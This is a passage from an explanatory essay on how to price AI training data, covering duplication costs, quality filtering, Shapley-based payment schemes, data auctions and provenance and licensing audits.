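Paying for quantity is also safe when the worker has little control over quality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes Grass, a network that pays people for their spare internet bandwidth and uses it to copy public web pages for AI companies. Contributors leave a browser extension running, so they have few opportunities to lower the quality. Hivemapper pays drivers for dashcam footage. A driver could film the same street every day, so Hivemapper adjusts the reward according to how fresh and unusual the images are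 and how much customers want that area.

### What padding costs the buyer

Duplicates can do more harm than their share of the tokens suggests. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web text. In each run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that the model saw many times. They kept the total fixed and varied the size of the pool.

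Moderate repetition of a medium-sized pool did the most damage. The worst case for the largest model was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times, which left it performing only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67% of the computing power. In their set-up, that would mean a model about 18% smaller, trained on about 18% fewer tokens. A buyer who took 10% off the price for duplicates would have paid too much. The 67% is an estimate from a curve fitted to only six runs, but the team consistently found the worst results at intermediate amounts of repetition.

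Under per-token pricing, two samples of the same size cost the same, even though one can train a much better model. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on different 138-billion-token samples of DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of English web pages that still contains many duplicates. The model trained on a sample that kept the original pattern of duplication averaged 34.1 across 22 tasks, while the model trained on a simple random sample, which contained few duplicates, averaged 44.4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25, the models scored 25.1 and 42.2 respectively.

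A buyer can remove exact copies with software, but reworded copies are harder to remove. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how training on each of 1,000 web texts, and on altered versions that included Chinese, French and German translations, would change a model's parameters. A text and its translation often pushed a weak model's parameters in unrelated directions, but the directions were increasingly similar in stronger models, so the translation taught those models less that was new.

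They summarise the effect in a formula for the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

A document's training effect comes partly from its meaning and partly from its wording. The share that comes from meaning, ρ, rises as models improve. Suppose a seller rewrites a million articles, each with a distinct meaning, until there are 10 million. If ρ is 0.1, these are worth about 5 million independent documents. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 1.1 million. The same files therefore contain less useful data for a stronger model.

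Kazdan and colleagues also looked for near-copies in a web-text collection and in a wholly machine-written one. As the samples grew, documents in both began to crowd together faster than expected, but in the machine-written collection this started at about a tenth of the sample size. The evidence about the effect on trained models is less direct, because their models were too small to recognise reworded copies well. They used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case.

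Hurried labels may be more harmful than padding. A large model may learn to recognize gibberish, but a wrong label can look exactly like a right one. Mohri and colleagues expect mislabelled data to do more harm than scrambled text.

### When less data gives a better model

The strongest evidence against a flat price per token comes from experiments in which a smaller dataset beats a larger one. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained classifiers to score about 500 million German web documents for coherence, factual content and educational value. Only about 5% of the documents passed all three filters, leaving 28 billion tokens. The team then trained 350-million-parameter models on various selections of the documents. Every model processed 100 billion tokens in total, so those with smaller datasets went through them several times. The team averaged each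 model's scores over six German-language tests.

| Dataset | Distinct tokens | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 |
| Coherence filter only | 100 billion | 1 | 36.48 |
| All three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| Another team's high-quality selection | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

At any flat price per token, the random sample would cost 3.6 times as much as the strictly filtered set and produce a worse model. The filtered set's lead grew slightly, from 4.89 points to 5.14, when the team trained models with 1 billion parameters. The lead also held for the smaller models when the team doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, about seven passes over the filtered text.

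The dataset in the last row of the table was also small and described as high quality, yet it did worse than the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that its makers used to judge the documents. A buyer who took small size or strict filtering as proof of quality would have chosen badly.

Fang and colleagues tested the trade-off in English with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-baseline, which contains roughly the best tenth of RefinedWeb as judged by a classifier. At several levels of computing power, ten passes over DCLM-baseline gave better models than one pass over RefinedWeb. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that limits how closely a model fits its training examples.

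More good text was still better than less. With 252 billion training tokens, the largest model scored 0.550 after one pass over fresh DCLM text and 0.523 after ten passes over a tenth as much text. Without the stronger weight decay, the model trained for ten passes scored only 0.489. Fang and colleagues expect the strict selection to lose its advantage when data is much scarcer than computing power. In that case, a couple of passes over the looser collection would probably work better.

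Pages that many websites copy tend to be better than average. Removing all duplicates before sampling gave a score of 41.7, below the 44.4 of the simple random sample, which was more likely to include a much-copied page. A buyer can therefore use the number of copies as a clue to quality without paying for each copy.

Buyers can also be too selective. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, because tiny selections of excellent text lack variety. For most buyers today, a token of strictly selected text seems to be worth several ordinary tokens, though this may not hold at the very large scale that Mohri and colleagues considered.

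### What could keep quality up

Apart from offering free samples or allowing tests before purchase, sellers can reassure buyers in several ways. Each works only under certain conditions.

The prospect of repeat orders can discourage a seller from delivering bad data. Suppose the buyer pays $1.50 for each good record, discovers the quality after using the data, and stops ordering after one bad delivery. The seller earns $0.30 a record from careful work and could earn $1.00 more by being careless, but only on one order. Careful work is therefore more profitable only if the seller expects at least four more orders of the same size. At a price of $1.25, the seller would need to expect more than twenty. The buyer must therefore pay well above cost and be able to recognise bad data eventually. Even then, the risk of losing future orders does not deter careless work on an order that the seller knows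 will be the last.

Reputation helps with one-off sales because other buyers can punish the seller too. Akerlof mentions restaurant chains on American highways, whose customers may never return to the same branch but know the name. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a contractor who owns an asset loses by neglecting it, so a customer can more safely pay for output. They suggest this helps explain why a magazine might pay freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage.

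Reputation works only if sellers keep the same name and buyers hear about bad deliveries. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) warns that online sellers can easily take a new name. Because data is easy to copy, one fraud can harm many buyers at once, perhaps before any of them complains. Private contracts make it harder for news of fraud to spread. One remedy is a third party that keeps records of cheating, but it needs a way to link a seller's new name to its old one.

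Warranties make the seller pay for defects, but they work only if the contract defines a defect that a court could verify and the seller has the money to pay. A promise that no more than 1% of records are duplicates is much easier to enforce than a promise that the data will improve a model, because the buyer's own training choices also affect the result. A refund may also be too small a penalty. If careless work saves the seller $1.00 and the refund is the $1.50 price, the warranty deters cheating only if the buyer can prove a defect at least two thirds of the time.

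Written descriptions of a dataset are weaker than warranties unless someone checks them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to datasheets, which describe a dataset's contents and how its makers collected it. If a careless seller can write the same datasheet as a careful one at the same cost, the buyer learns nothing from it. Datasheets become useful to buyers when an audit makes false claims expensive for sellers.

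Buyers who pay only after accepting the work don't have to recover money later. Allen and colleagues describe Oraichain, a network that sells AI outputs and data feeds to blockchain programs. Each request comes with test cases, and suppliers receive nothing unless they pass enough of them. The AI marketplace SingularityNET instead holds the buyer's money until delivery, which protects the buyer from a supplier who sends nothing but not from one who sends poor work. With training data, a buyer who runs the acceptance test alone could reject a good dataset and keep a copy. The parties need to agree on the test in advance, and preferably have someone else run it.

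Sellers can also start working towards the buyer's test at the expense of everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A data seller who knew a buyer's test questions could likewise slip them into the training records. Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a public collection of document images and found that about 35% of the test images, and 82% of those showing product specifications, had an exact or near copy among the training images. A buyer needs test questions that the seller has never seen, and still has to search the delivered data for copies of them.

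## The case for paying by measured contribution to a model

A buyer can use test questions that the seller has never seen to set a price as well as to catch bad data. The buyer can train a model with and without the dataset, compare the scores on those questions and pay for the difference. Beibei Li, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an episode of Wharton Human-AI Research's webinar series *AI Horizons* that a dataset that makes a model much more accurate should cost more than one that makes little difference.

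Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) designed a market around this idea in *A Marketplace for Data*. Their example is a logistics company that wants to forecast demand and could buy visitor counts from many shops. It can't sensibly bid for any one shop's counts because it can't tell in advance which will help. But it knows what bad forecasts cost, so it can offer, say, $1,000 for each percentage point of extra accuracy and leave the choice of data to the market. Data is worth μ × G to the buyer, where G is the gain in accuracy and μ is the value of one unit of gain.

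Several shops' counts improve the forecast together, so the market also has to decide how much of the gain to credit to each.

### Dividing the credit

Let v(S) be the gain from training on a set of datasets S, and let N be the set of all the datasets on offer. The leave-one-out value of dataset i is the loss from removing it:

v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, which Azcoitia and colleagues used to compare the features of listings, can also divide credit among datasets. It averages what dataset i adds when it arrives, over every possible order of arrival:

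φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that excludes i, |S| is the number of datasets in S, and n is the total number of datasets. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the datasets in S come before i.

Suppose hospitals A and B sell nearly identical collections of scans, while hospital C sells something different. The gains in accuracy, in percentage points, are:

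| Datasets used | Gain |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 12 |
| C alone | 6 |
| A and B | 13 |
| A and C, or B and C | 18 |
| All three | 19 |

Removing A lowers the gain from 19 to 18, so A's leave-one-out value is 1, and so is B's. Removing C lowers the gain to 13, so C's value is 6. The Shapley value averages what each adds over all orders of arrival. A adds 12 points in the half of the orders where it arrives before B and 1 point in the other half, so its Shapley value is 6.5. C adds 6 points whenever it arrives, so its Shapley value is still 6.

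| Seller | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Shapley if A submits its data twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| B | 1 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 19 |

The two methods differ on which dataset is worth most and on the total paid to sellers. At $1,000 a point, the Shapley value divides the full $19,000 among the sellers, while leave-one-out pays them only $8,000.

Agarwal and colleagues reject leave-one-out because two sellers of identical data would each get nothing, however useful the data was. They prefer the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable datasets earn the same, a dataset that never helps earns nothing, and a seller's values for two tasks can be added together. The survey of data markets by Zhang and colleagues cites many other proposals to divide revenue this way.

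Those are good reasons for using the Shapley value to divide a payment the buyer has already made, but weaker reasons for a buyer to accept it as a price. A buyer that already has A and C gains only one point from B and shouldn't pay more than $1,000 for it. If A and B set their own prices, each would have to come down to about $1,000 to avoid being left out. Paying each hospital $6,500 therefore requires a marketplace that sets the prices for everyone.

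The Shapley value also rewards copying. A and B supply the same 11 points of improvement, and each supplies one point of its own. When A submits its scans a second time, three datasets share the 11 points, and two of those datasets are A's. A's pay rises by about $1,800, all at B's expense, although the model is no better. Under leave-one-out, A would lose all its pay by submitting the copy, because removing either version would not change the model's performance.

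### A full market, from bid to payment

In the market that Agarwal and colleagues designed, the marketplace sets a price per unit of accuracy before each buyer arrives. The buyer submits its prediction task and a bid. If the bid is at least the price, the marketplace uses all the data at full quality. If it is lower, the marketplace degrades the data, for example by adding noise or blanking out some entries. The further the bid falls short, the more it degrades the data. The marketplace then trains a model and measures the gain in accuracy. The buyer receives predictions and never sees the data, which avoids the inspection problem.

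The payment follows a rule from Roger Myerson's theory of auctions:

payment = b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

Here b is the bid and G(z) is the gain that a bid of z would have produced. Suppose the price is $1,000 a point, the full data is worth 10 points, and a buyer that bids half the price gets half the gain. For a buyer that truly values a point at $1,000, the results are:

| Bid per point | Gain in points | Payment | Value minus payment |
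|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $1,500 | 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best for the buyer whenever a higher bid never leads to worse predictions. A buyer who bids low loses accuracy worth more than the money saved, and bidding high changes nothing.

After each sale, the marketplace calculates how much each price on a list would have earned from that buyer, and becomes more likely to choose the prices that would have earned more. As the number of buyers grows, its average revenue approaches that of the best single price. This guarantee assumes that each buyer buys only once. A company that buys every week might bid low to bring down next week's price.

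To discourage copying, the marketplace multiplies each seller's Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the dataset's total similarity to all the others and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two sellers of identical data would each get half without the penalty, but about 18% with λ = 1. If one of them also submits a copy, its combined share falls to about 9%.

The defence is expensive for honest sellers. Two sellers who independently collected the same data now share 37% of the money, and neither gets the other 63%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous. Three identical datasets could come from three honest sellers, or from two sellers, one of whom made a copy. If the marketplace can't tell which and splits all the money equally, the copier gets two thirds instead of half. Checking sellers' identities would help, although a seller could still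 pass a copy to a friend.

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) also objects that the similarity penalty penalizes data that is naturally correlated. For markets that sell data for regression, it proposes a different way to calculate the gain when some datasets are missing. Under this method, copying data doesn't change a seller's total reward. Another option is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other datasets. Copying then never raises a seller's reward, though it may lower it.

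### Estimating contribution from gradients

Leave-one-out and Shapley values normally require training many models. Influence-based methods try to predict the effect of a record from a single model. They use gradients, which list how much the model's loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A training step on a record moves the parameters against that record's gradient. If the gradient for one of the buyer's test examples points in a similar direction, the same step will also improve the model on the test. The simplest score is therefore the dot product of the two gradients:

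influence = ∇L(test example) · ∇L(training record)

A negative score means that training on the record would make the model worse on the test.

Scoring each dataset separately misses overlap, as Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, show with a small example. The target gradient is (1, 1). Two identical datasets have the gradient (1, 0.1), and a third has (0, 1). The identical datasets each score 1.1 and the third scores 1.0, so a buyer choosing the top two would get the same data twice. One copy plus 0.9 of the third dataset matches the target exactly. Zeng and colleagues therefore choose all the weights w together, by minimising

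½ wᵀKw − λβᵀw

where β holds each dataset's match with the target, K holds the datasets' similarity to one another, and λ sets the balance between them. Two similar datasets add to the first term if both get large weights. The weights can be negative, for data that would harm the model.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to each small training step and adds up the results. For a single small step, a record's Shapley value is approximately its gradient dot product multiplied by the learning rate, so the method requires no retraining. The fastest version takes about as long as ordinary training. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the approximation was typically within 10% of the true change in loss at each step, and a more detailed version was within 4%.

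The method can also filter training data. It gave a negative value to about 16% of the text in the Pile, a public collection that its makers had already filtered, and removing that text made training faster and the model better. However, the method doesn't stop copying, because a record that appears twice in training is scored each time.

### Fairshare: what happens when low pay drives sellers away

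*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) combines valuation with prices set by sellers. Everyone can see an estimate of how much each dataset would improve each buyer's model. A buyer will pay up to the value of that improvement or its remaining budget, whichever is smaller. The seller picks the price that earns the most. If one buyer would pay $100 and another $60, the seller charges $60 and sells to both. If the second buyer would pay only $40, the seller charges $100 and sells only to the first.

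Each simulated market had two buyers and ten sellers and ran for 100 periods. The buyers used small open models, either Pythia with 410 million or 1 billion parameters or Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The sellers offered sets of 300 examples from public collections of mathematics problems (MathQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) or questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA). The researchers compared the "fairshare" price with half that price, a random lower price, and a fixed price equal to 10% of the data's average value.

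Buyers did well at first under the lowest price, but sellers left and the supply of data collapsed. The fairshare price had given the richer buyer the greatest total benefit after 32 to 44 periods, depending on how heavily the buyer discounted the future. The poorer buyer gave up some benefit early in return for a better supply later.

The collapse follows largely from the assumption that a seller's chance of staying in the market is multiplied each period by the price it received divided by the fairshare price. At half price, only about 3% of sellers would remain after five periods. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues cite studies of underpaid online annotators dating back to 2009, which suggests that many workers leave much more slowly. If they do, a buyer could profit from low prices for longer than the simulation indicates. The "poorer" buyer was also not very poor, since its budget covered at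 least 90% of the combined value of all the data on sale.

The "fairshare" price is also less fair than its name suggests. With a single buyer, it equals the buyer's whole budget or the full value of the data, whichever is smaller. The buyer benefits only because the model assumes a budget that is, on average, smaller than the data's value, and without that limit the seller would take the entire gain.

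A separate experiment compared ways of valuing individual examples. Buyers used gradient scores, BM25 word matching, random values or the same value for every example, then fine-tuned their models on 2,000 or 4,000 purchased examples. The simple gradient score gave the best balance of performance and cost. This supports using valuation to choose data more than it supports using it to pay people, because the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the measured effect of one training step on MathQA, and 0.42 on PIQA. A buyer can tolerate errors that cancel out over thousands of examples, but a seller with one dataset may be badly underpaid.

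### An auction for data of unknown quality

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) drops the assumption that everyone knows what the data is worth. In its auction, each seller knows its cost per record, c, and the error variance of its records, V. The buyer knows neither and sees only an asking price and a claimed variance before choosing a seller. It can examine the data after delivery.

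The buyer wants to estimate some quantity, and n records give an estimate with variance V/n. The buyer scores each seller by multiplying its asking price by its claimed variance, which gives a price per unit of information, and buys from the seller with the lowest score. It pays that seller at the second-lowest score, so a seller that asks for more than its cost can lose the sale but can't raise its pay.

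With σ² set to 1, the good records from the earlier example have a variance of 1 and cost $1.20, so an honest seller's score is 1.20. The poor records have a variance of 4 and cost $0.20, giving a score of 0.80. The seller of poor records wins, which is right for this task because its information is cheaper. If the buyer values a reduction of 0.001 in variance at $1,200, the auction's formulas give the first row below. The second row shows what happens if the winner claims a variance of 2.

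| Claimed variance | Records bought | Price per record | Total payment | Seller's cost | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 4,000 | $0.30 | $1,200 | $800 | 0.001 |
| 2 (false) | 2,000 | $0.60 | $1,200 | $400 | 0.002 |

The lie doubles both the seller's profit and the variance of the buyer's estimate. To prevent this, the buyer estimates the variance from the delivered records and pays nothing if the result is higher than the seller claimed. If this test were perfect, every seller would do best by being honest.

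A real test sometimes fails honest sellers, so they need a safety margin. To get this margin, a seller can ask for c/(1 − λ) and claim a variance of V + τ, where λ and τ are small. The main theorem guarantees that this seller does not lose money on average and could not do much better with any other report, whatever the other sellers report. Both adjustments, and the most the seller could gain by reporting something else, shrink towards zero as the order grows. The theorem requires the buyer's estimate of the variance to become accurate in large samples, and it does not cover sellers whose cost or variance is at the maximum the auction allows.

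If sellers behave this way, the buyer's cost from imperfect testing also disappears in large orders. The buyer still pays for the lack of competition, because the second-best seller sets the price. In the example, the buyer's spending plus the cost it assigns to error is about 22% higher than if it had known everything and bought at cost.

Hu and colleagues tested the auction in a simulation with CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people have labelled. Sellers differed in how many independent labels they actually supplied for each image. Without a test, a seller did best by exaggerating as much as possible. With a lenient test, its best claim was slightly below the truth. With a strict test, its best claim was much lower, so strictness did not make claims more accurate.

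The auction suits measurements better than novels or legal reasoning because it reduces quality to one number that the buyer can estimate from the records. A test of variance would miss an error that all the labellers share. A seller could also invent records that agree closely with one another, a problem the theorem avoids only by assuming that the quality of each seller's data is fixed. The auction buys from only one seller, but a model developer usually wants a mixture.

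### The cost and noise of measurement

An exact Shapley calculation for 20 datasets requires measuring the gain from each of 2²⁰ combinations, which means training more than a million models. Sampling random orders helps, but under Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee, estimating every share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would still take about 14,800 orders per seller. This might be practical for a forecasting model that trains in a second, but not for a large language model. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes another shortcut, which counts the remaining contributions in an order as zero once extra data has almost stopped improving the model.

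Another answer is to measure each dataset's contribution on a small model and apply the results to a large one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) recommends this but acknowledges that it works only if the datasets' relative contributions stay stable as models grow. The filtering experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that they may not, because some text that helped the larger models would have had a negative value if measured on the smallest one.

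Valuation during a single training run avoids both problems, but the buyer must already have the data and have trained on it. Buyers can therefore use the method to divide a payment afterwards, but not to choose which licences to sign.

Training is also partly random, because developers usually start from random parameters and shuffle the data. Suppose scores from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The measured difference between one run with a dataset and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.7. At $1,000 a point, a dataset worth one point could easily earn $300 or $1,700. Averaging 25 runs of each kind would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.14. Wang and colleagues report that Shapley values from retraining are highly unstable for this reason. Their method measures each record's effect in the run that actually took place, which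 gives a definite answer. But a seller still benefits if their records happened to arrive at a good moment in that run.

### One dataset, many values

Even a perfect measurement would not give a dataset a single price. Zeng and colleagues define value relative to a particular task and set of alternatives, and do not assume that a price for one model or training procedure applies to another. In the hospital example, B's scans have a Shapley value of 6.5 if the buyer starts with nothing, but are worth one point if the buyer already owns A's scans. B can't check what the buyer owns, so it can't tell whether a low offer is fair.

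A dataset's measured contribution also depends on the training schedule. Wang and colleagues found that general text contributes most early in training, when a model is learning basic grammar and common knowledge. Text close to the final task contributes more later. A developer could therefore change a dataset's measured value by changing when the model sees it.

These differences make prices hard to predict. A seller deciding whether to spend $100,000 on new scans would need to guess who will buy them, what data those buyers will already own and what tests they will run.

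### Who reports the gain

A buyer that pays for improvement has a reason to understate it. In the design by Agarwal and colleagues, the marketplace trains the model and measures the gain, so the buyer can't hide the result, but they assume that the buyer submits its real task. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) proposes encouraging this by giving each participant a model suited only to the task it submitted, so that a buyer that submits a false task gets a less useful model.

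This protection depends on the buyer letting someone else do the training. A large AI lab would probably refuse to hand over its model, its private tests and its training methods to a marketplace. If the lab trains the model itself, the seller has to trust the score the lab reports. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same valuations, perhaps from the platform. They also describe royalties, under which a buyer pays a share of the value its model later earns, but the seller would then have to trust the buyer's accounts as well.

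The procurement auction relies on a test that the buyer runs alone, and such tests are usually open to cheating. In the main version, the buyer keeps the data even when the seller fails, so a dishonest buyer could declare a failure and save the entire $1,200. Hu and colleagues note that their result still holds for large orders if the buyer discards the failed data and buys elsewhere, but deletion is hard to verify.

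### What data marketplaces do now

Common practice differs from these designs. Zeng and colleagues describe marketplaces that sell each dataset whole, under a one-time licence paid for up front, often after the buyer has seen only a small preview. The price is therefore set before anyone has measured how much the data improves the buyer's model, except through small test runs that a seller may allow before purchase. Even the Chinese developers that blacklist suppliers after testing their data change only future orders, not the price of the data they tested.

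These studies support contribution-based prices with theory and simulations. *UxV-DPN* (Baghcheband, Soares and Reis, 2025) describes another simulation, in which five software agents traded data from 48 public datasets at prices that depended on a version of the Shapley value. Buyers who negotiated got more than 80% of the accuracy they got under a simpler fixed-price scheme, at nearly half the cost. But the agents used a very simple classifier, and the buyer based its opening offer on the seller's valuation without checking it. Li suggests that companies try royalties for the people who label their data, and that governments try fair pricing in public projects such as healthcare. Such trials would test whether sellers accept prices that depend on someone else's model.

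## The case for making documented origin part of the price

A dataset can make a model much better and still be a bad purchase, because the buyer may have no right to use it. Testing the model won't reveal this. As Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, nobody can check a licence, a copyright or a person's consent by looking at the data, and doubts can remain even after an investigation. Buyers therefore have a reason to pay for records of where data came from.

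### What a record of origin is worth

A record of origin can support the buyer's legal right to use the data, provide evidence about quality, and identify the people who made it so that someone can pay them. The value of the legal right is the easiest to estimate. A buyer should pay at most about

V − pL

where V is what the data would add to its income, p is the chance that an owner brings a successful claim, and L is what the claim would cost. Suppose V is $1 million, p is 10% and L is $3 million. The data is then worth $700,000. A record that cuts p to 2% raises this to $940,000, so the record is worth up to $240,000 even though the data itself is unchanged. In practice neither side knows p very well.

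A false record can lead a buyer to set p far too low. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. It circulated under the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use, although the copyright holders had granted no such rights. The Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023, after developers had trained several well-known models on it.

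A record of origin can help a buyer judge quality by showing when and how someone collected the data, whether a language model wrote it, and which older collections it draws on. Knowing the older collections helps the buyer predict overlap with data it already has. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the sources of 1,858 text datasets and found that about 15% drew on Wikipedia. A buyer that already has Wikipedia would want to know whether a dataset is one of these before buying it.

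Paying authors requires the most detailed records of origin. One licence can cover a million forum posts, but royalties require a name and an account for each author. These details are worth little to a buyer unless a contract or law obliges it to pay authors, or it needs them to keep writing. They could be worth more to a marketplace that divides money among sellers by Shapley value, because a seller there can raise its share by submitting the same data twice. If reliable records showed that two datasets had the same source, the marketplace could count them once without penalising sellers whose data merely looked similar.

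### How missing records could keep pay low

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, argue that missing provenance, weak bargaining power and lump-sum pricing reinforce one another. For example, a photographer's pictures may reach an AI lab through a stock library that has dropped her name from the files. She can't show that the lab used them, so she has little to bargain with. The library negotiates for thousands of photographers and accepts a lump sum, so later uses of the pictures earn her nothing. She then has no financial reason to keep her consent records up to date or look out for misuse, and the next buyer gets even poorer records.

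Jia and colleagues think this will eventually hurt AI developers too, because people who earn nothing from their data will supply less of it. Their evidence on pay is thin, since only six of the 73 public deals they collected mention sharing revenue with creators, and the amount is public for just one. Their finding that documented royalties round to zero may therefore reflect secrecy as much as low pay.

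The links in the cycle also look weaker for some sellers than for others. News Corp presumably knows who wrote its articles, so missing records can't explain why it took what appears to be a flat fee from OpenAI. A flat fee spares both sides an argument about how much the articles improved a model, and some sellers may prefer guaranteed money. Royalties need good records, but a creator who has them and lacks bargaining power could still end up with a lump sum or nothing.

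Jia and colleagues propose an Equitable Data-Value Exchange (EDVEX) to break the cycle. A developer would describe a task to the exchange, which would train small models on samples from many sellers to predict which combination of datasets would most help the full-sized model. The chosen sellers would form a temporary union for that task. Developers could bid for the bundle or pay a price tied to the predicted improvement, perhaps with a share of later revenue. The exchange would then divide the money among the sellers, for example by Shapley value.

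The exchange would also track lineage, the chain of sources and changes behind each dataset and model. Every dataset, model and intermediate file would carry a list of its sources and how they affected it. Ideally, ordinary training software such as PyTorch would write this list automatically. Jia and colleagues leave several hard problems open. The list might have to cover millions of creators without becoming too large to store, and it would need to include choices such as filtering rules, which developers might prefer to keep secret.

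EDVEX is a sketch that nobody has piloted. It would share the problems of contribution-based pricing, including the risk that tests on small models mislead buyers of data for large ones. It also offers little to people whose data is easy to replace. If 10,000 people can each supply similar restaurant reviews and a developer needs 1,000 of them, proof of authorship won't stop the price from falling. Jia and colleagues suggest that unions could set minimum terms, but accept that the problem remains for data that really is abundant.

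### How often licence labels are wrong

To show that records are poor, Jia and colleagues cite an October 2023 audit by Longpre and colleagues, in which more than 70% of over 1,800 datasets had licence omissions and those with licences had error rates above 50%. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024). The audit covers data for fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt a trained model to follow instructions or do particular tasks, but not the much larger collections used earlier in training.

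Longpre and colleagues compared the labels on three websites with licences that they traced by hand. GitHub hosts code, Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and Papers with Code linked research papers to their data. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself. They then sorted the datasets into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, or unspecified. The audit's counts give these rates:

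| Website | Datasets with no stated licence | Stated licences in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 14% |

The error rate among stated licences therefore exceeds 50% only on Hugging Face. The websites also omitted many licences that could be found elsewhere. After the hand search, only about 31% of the datasets still had no licence, so a buyer willing to do some reading could have filled in more than half of the blanks. Longpre and colleagues think many of the wrong labels arose because contributors applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

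Later audits followed licences from datasets to models to the applications built on them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets labelled with three licences that allow almost any use, provided that the user keeps the licence text and copyright notice. Of these datasets, 96.5% did not include the licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. Most of the datasets' owners probably did mean to allow reuse, but a buyer who later had to prove permission would have little evidence.

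*Don't Trust the Label*, from July 2026, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one component with no declared licence. One popular language model carries a permissive label although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. Licences with that requirement survived from dataset to application in only 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive ones. Courts may not treat every model as legally derived from its training data, so a changed label isn't necessarily a breach. The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and licensing could be better or worse among the rest.

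### What a dishonest seller could still fake

A dataset label is the cheapest kind of record to produce and the easiest to fake, since the seller can type in a false one. Even an honest label may overstate the seller's rights. Longpre and colleagues note that licensing a dataset presupposes that its creator owns rights in it, while many creators have only compiled text that other people wrote. Their tool generates a "Data Provenance Card", which lists a dataset's sources, creators and licences in a form that software can search. The card makes checking faster, but it still relies on what the creators reported.

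A digital signature lets buyers detect later changes to a record. The signer's software computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is still the same. A pirate can sign a stolen novel too, so buyers need a signature from someone they have reason to trust, such as the publisher, which a seller can't forge without the publisher's key. A dishonest seller could still remove the signature and offer the novel as unsigned text, so buyers would have to refuse unsigned files or pay less for them.

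Lineage logs record each step, such as merging two files or removing duplicates. If the software writes the log automatically and the seller can't edit it, it is hard to invent a step. The seller can still hide whatever happened before logging began. Someone could copy a competitor's database, reword the entries and load them as original work, and the log would be accurate from that point on. Software companies have tools that trace licences through the components of a program, but Jewitt and colleagues found none that could automatically do the same along a chain of datasets, models and applications.

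A warranty of title is the seller's promise that it has the right to sell. An indemnity is a promise to cover the buyer's losses if someone else makes a claim. These can discourage dishonest sellers because a false promise costs more to keep. If a claim would cost $3 million, a seller with a 2% chance of facing one expects to pay $60,000, while a seller of pirated books with a 50% chance expects to pay $1.5 million. But the pirated-book seller might sell through a company that has only $100,000 to lose, which reduces the expected cost to $50,000, less than the honest seller's. An indemnity, like a warranty of quality, therefore protects the buyer only up to the amount the seller or its insurer can pay.

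### What the law makes developers disclose

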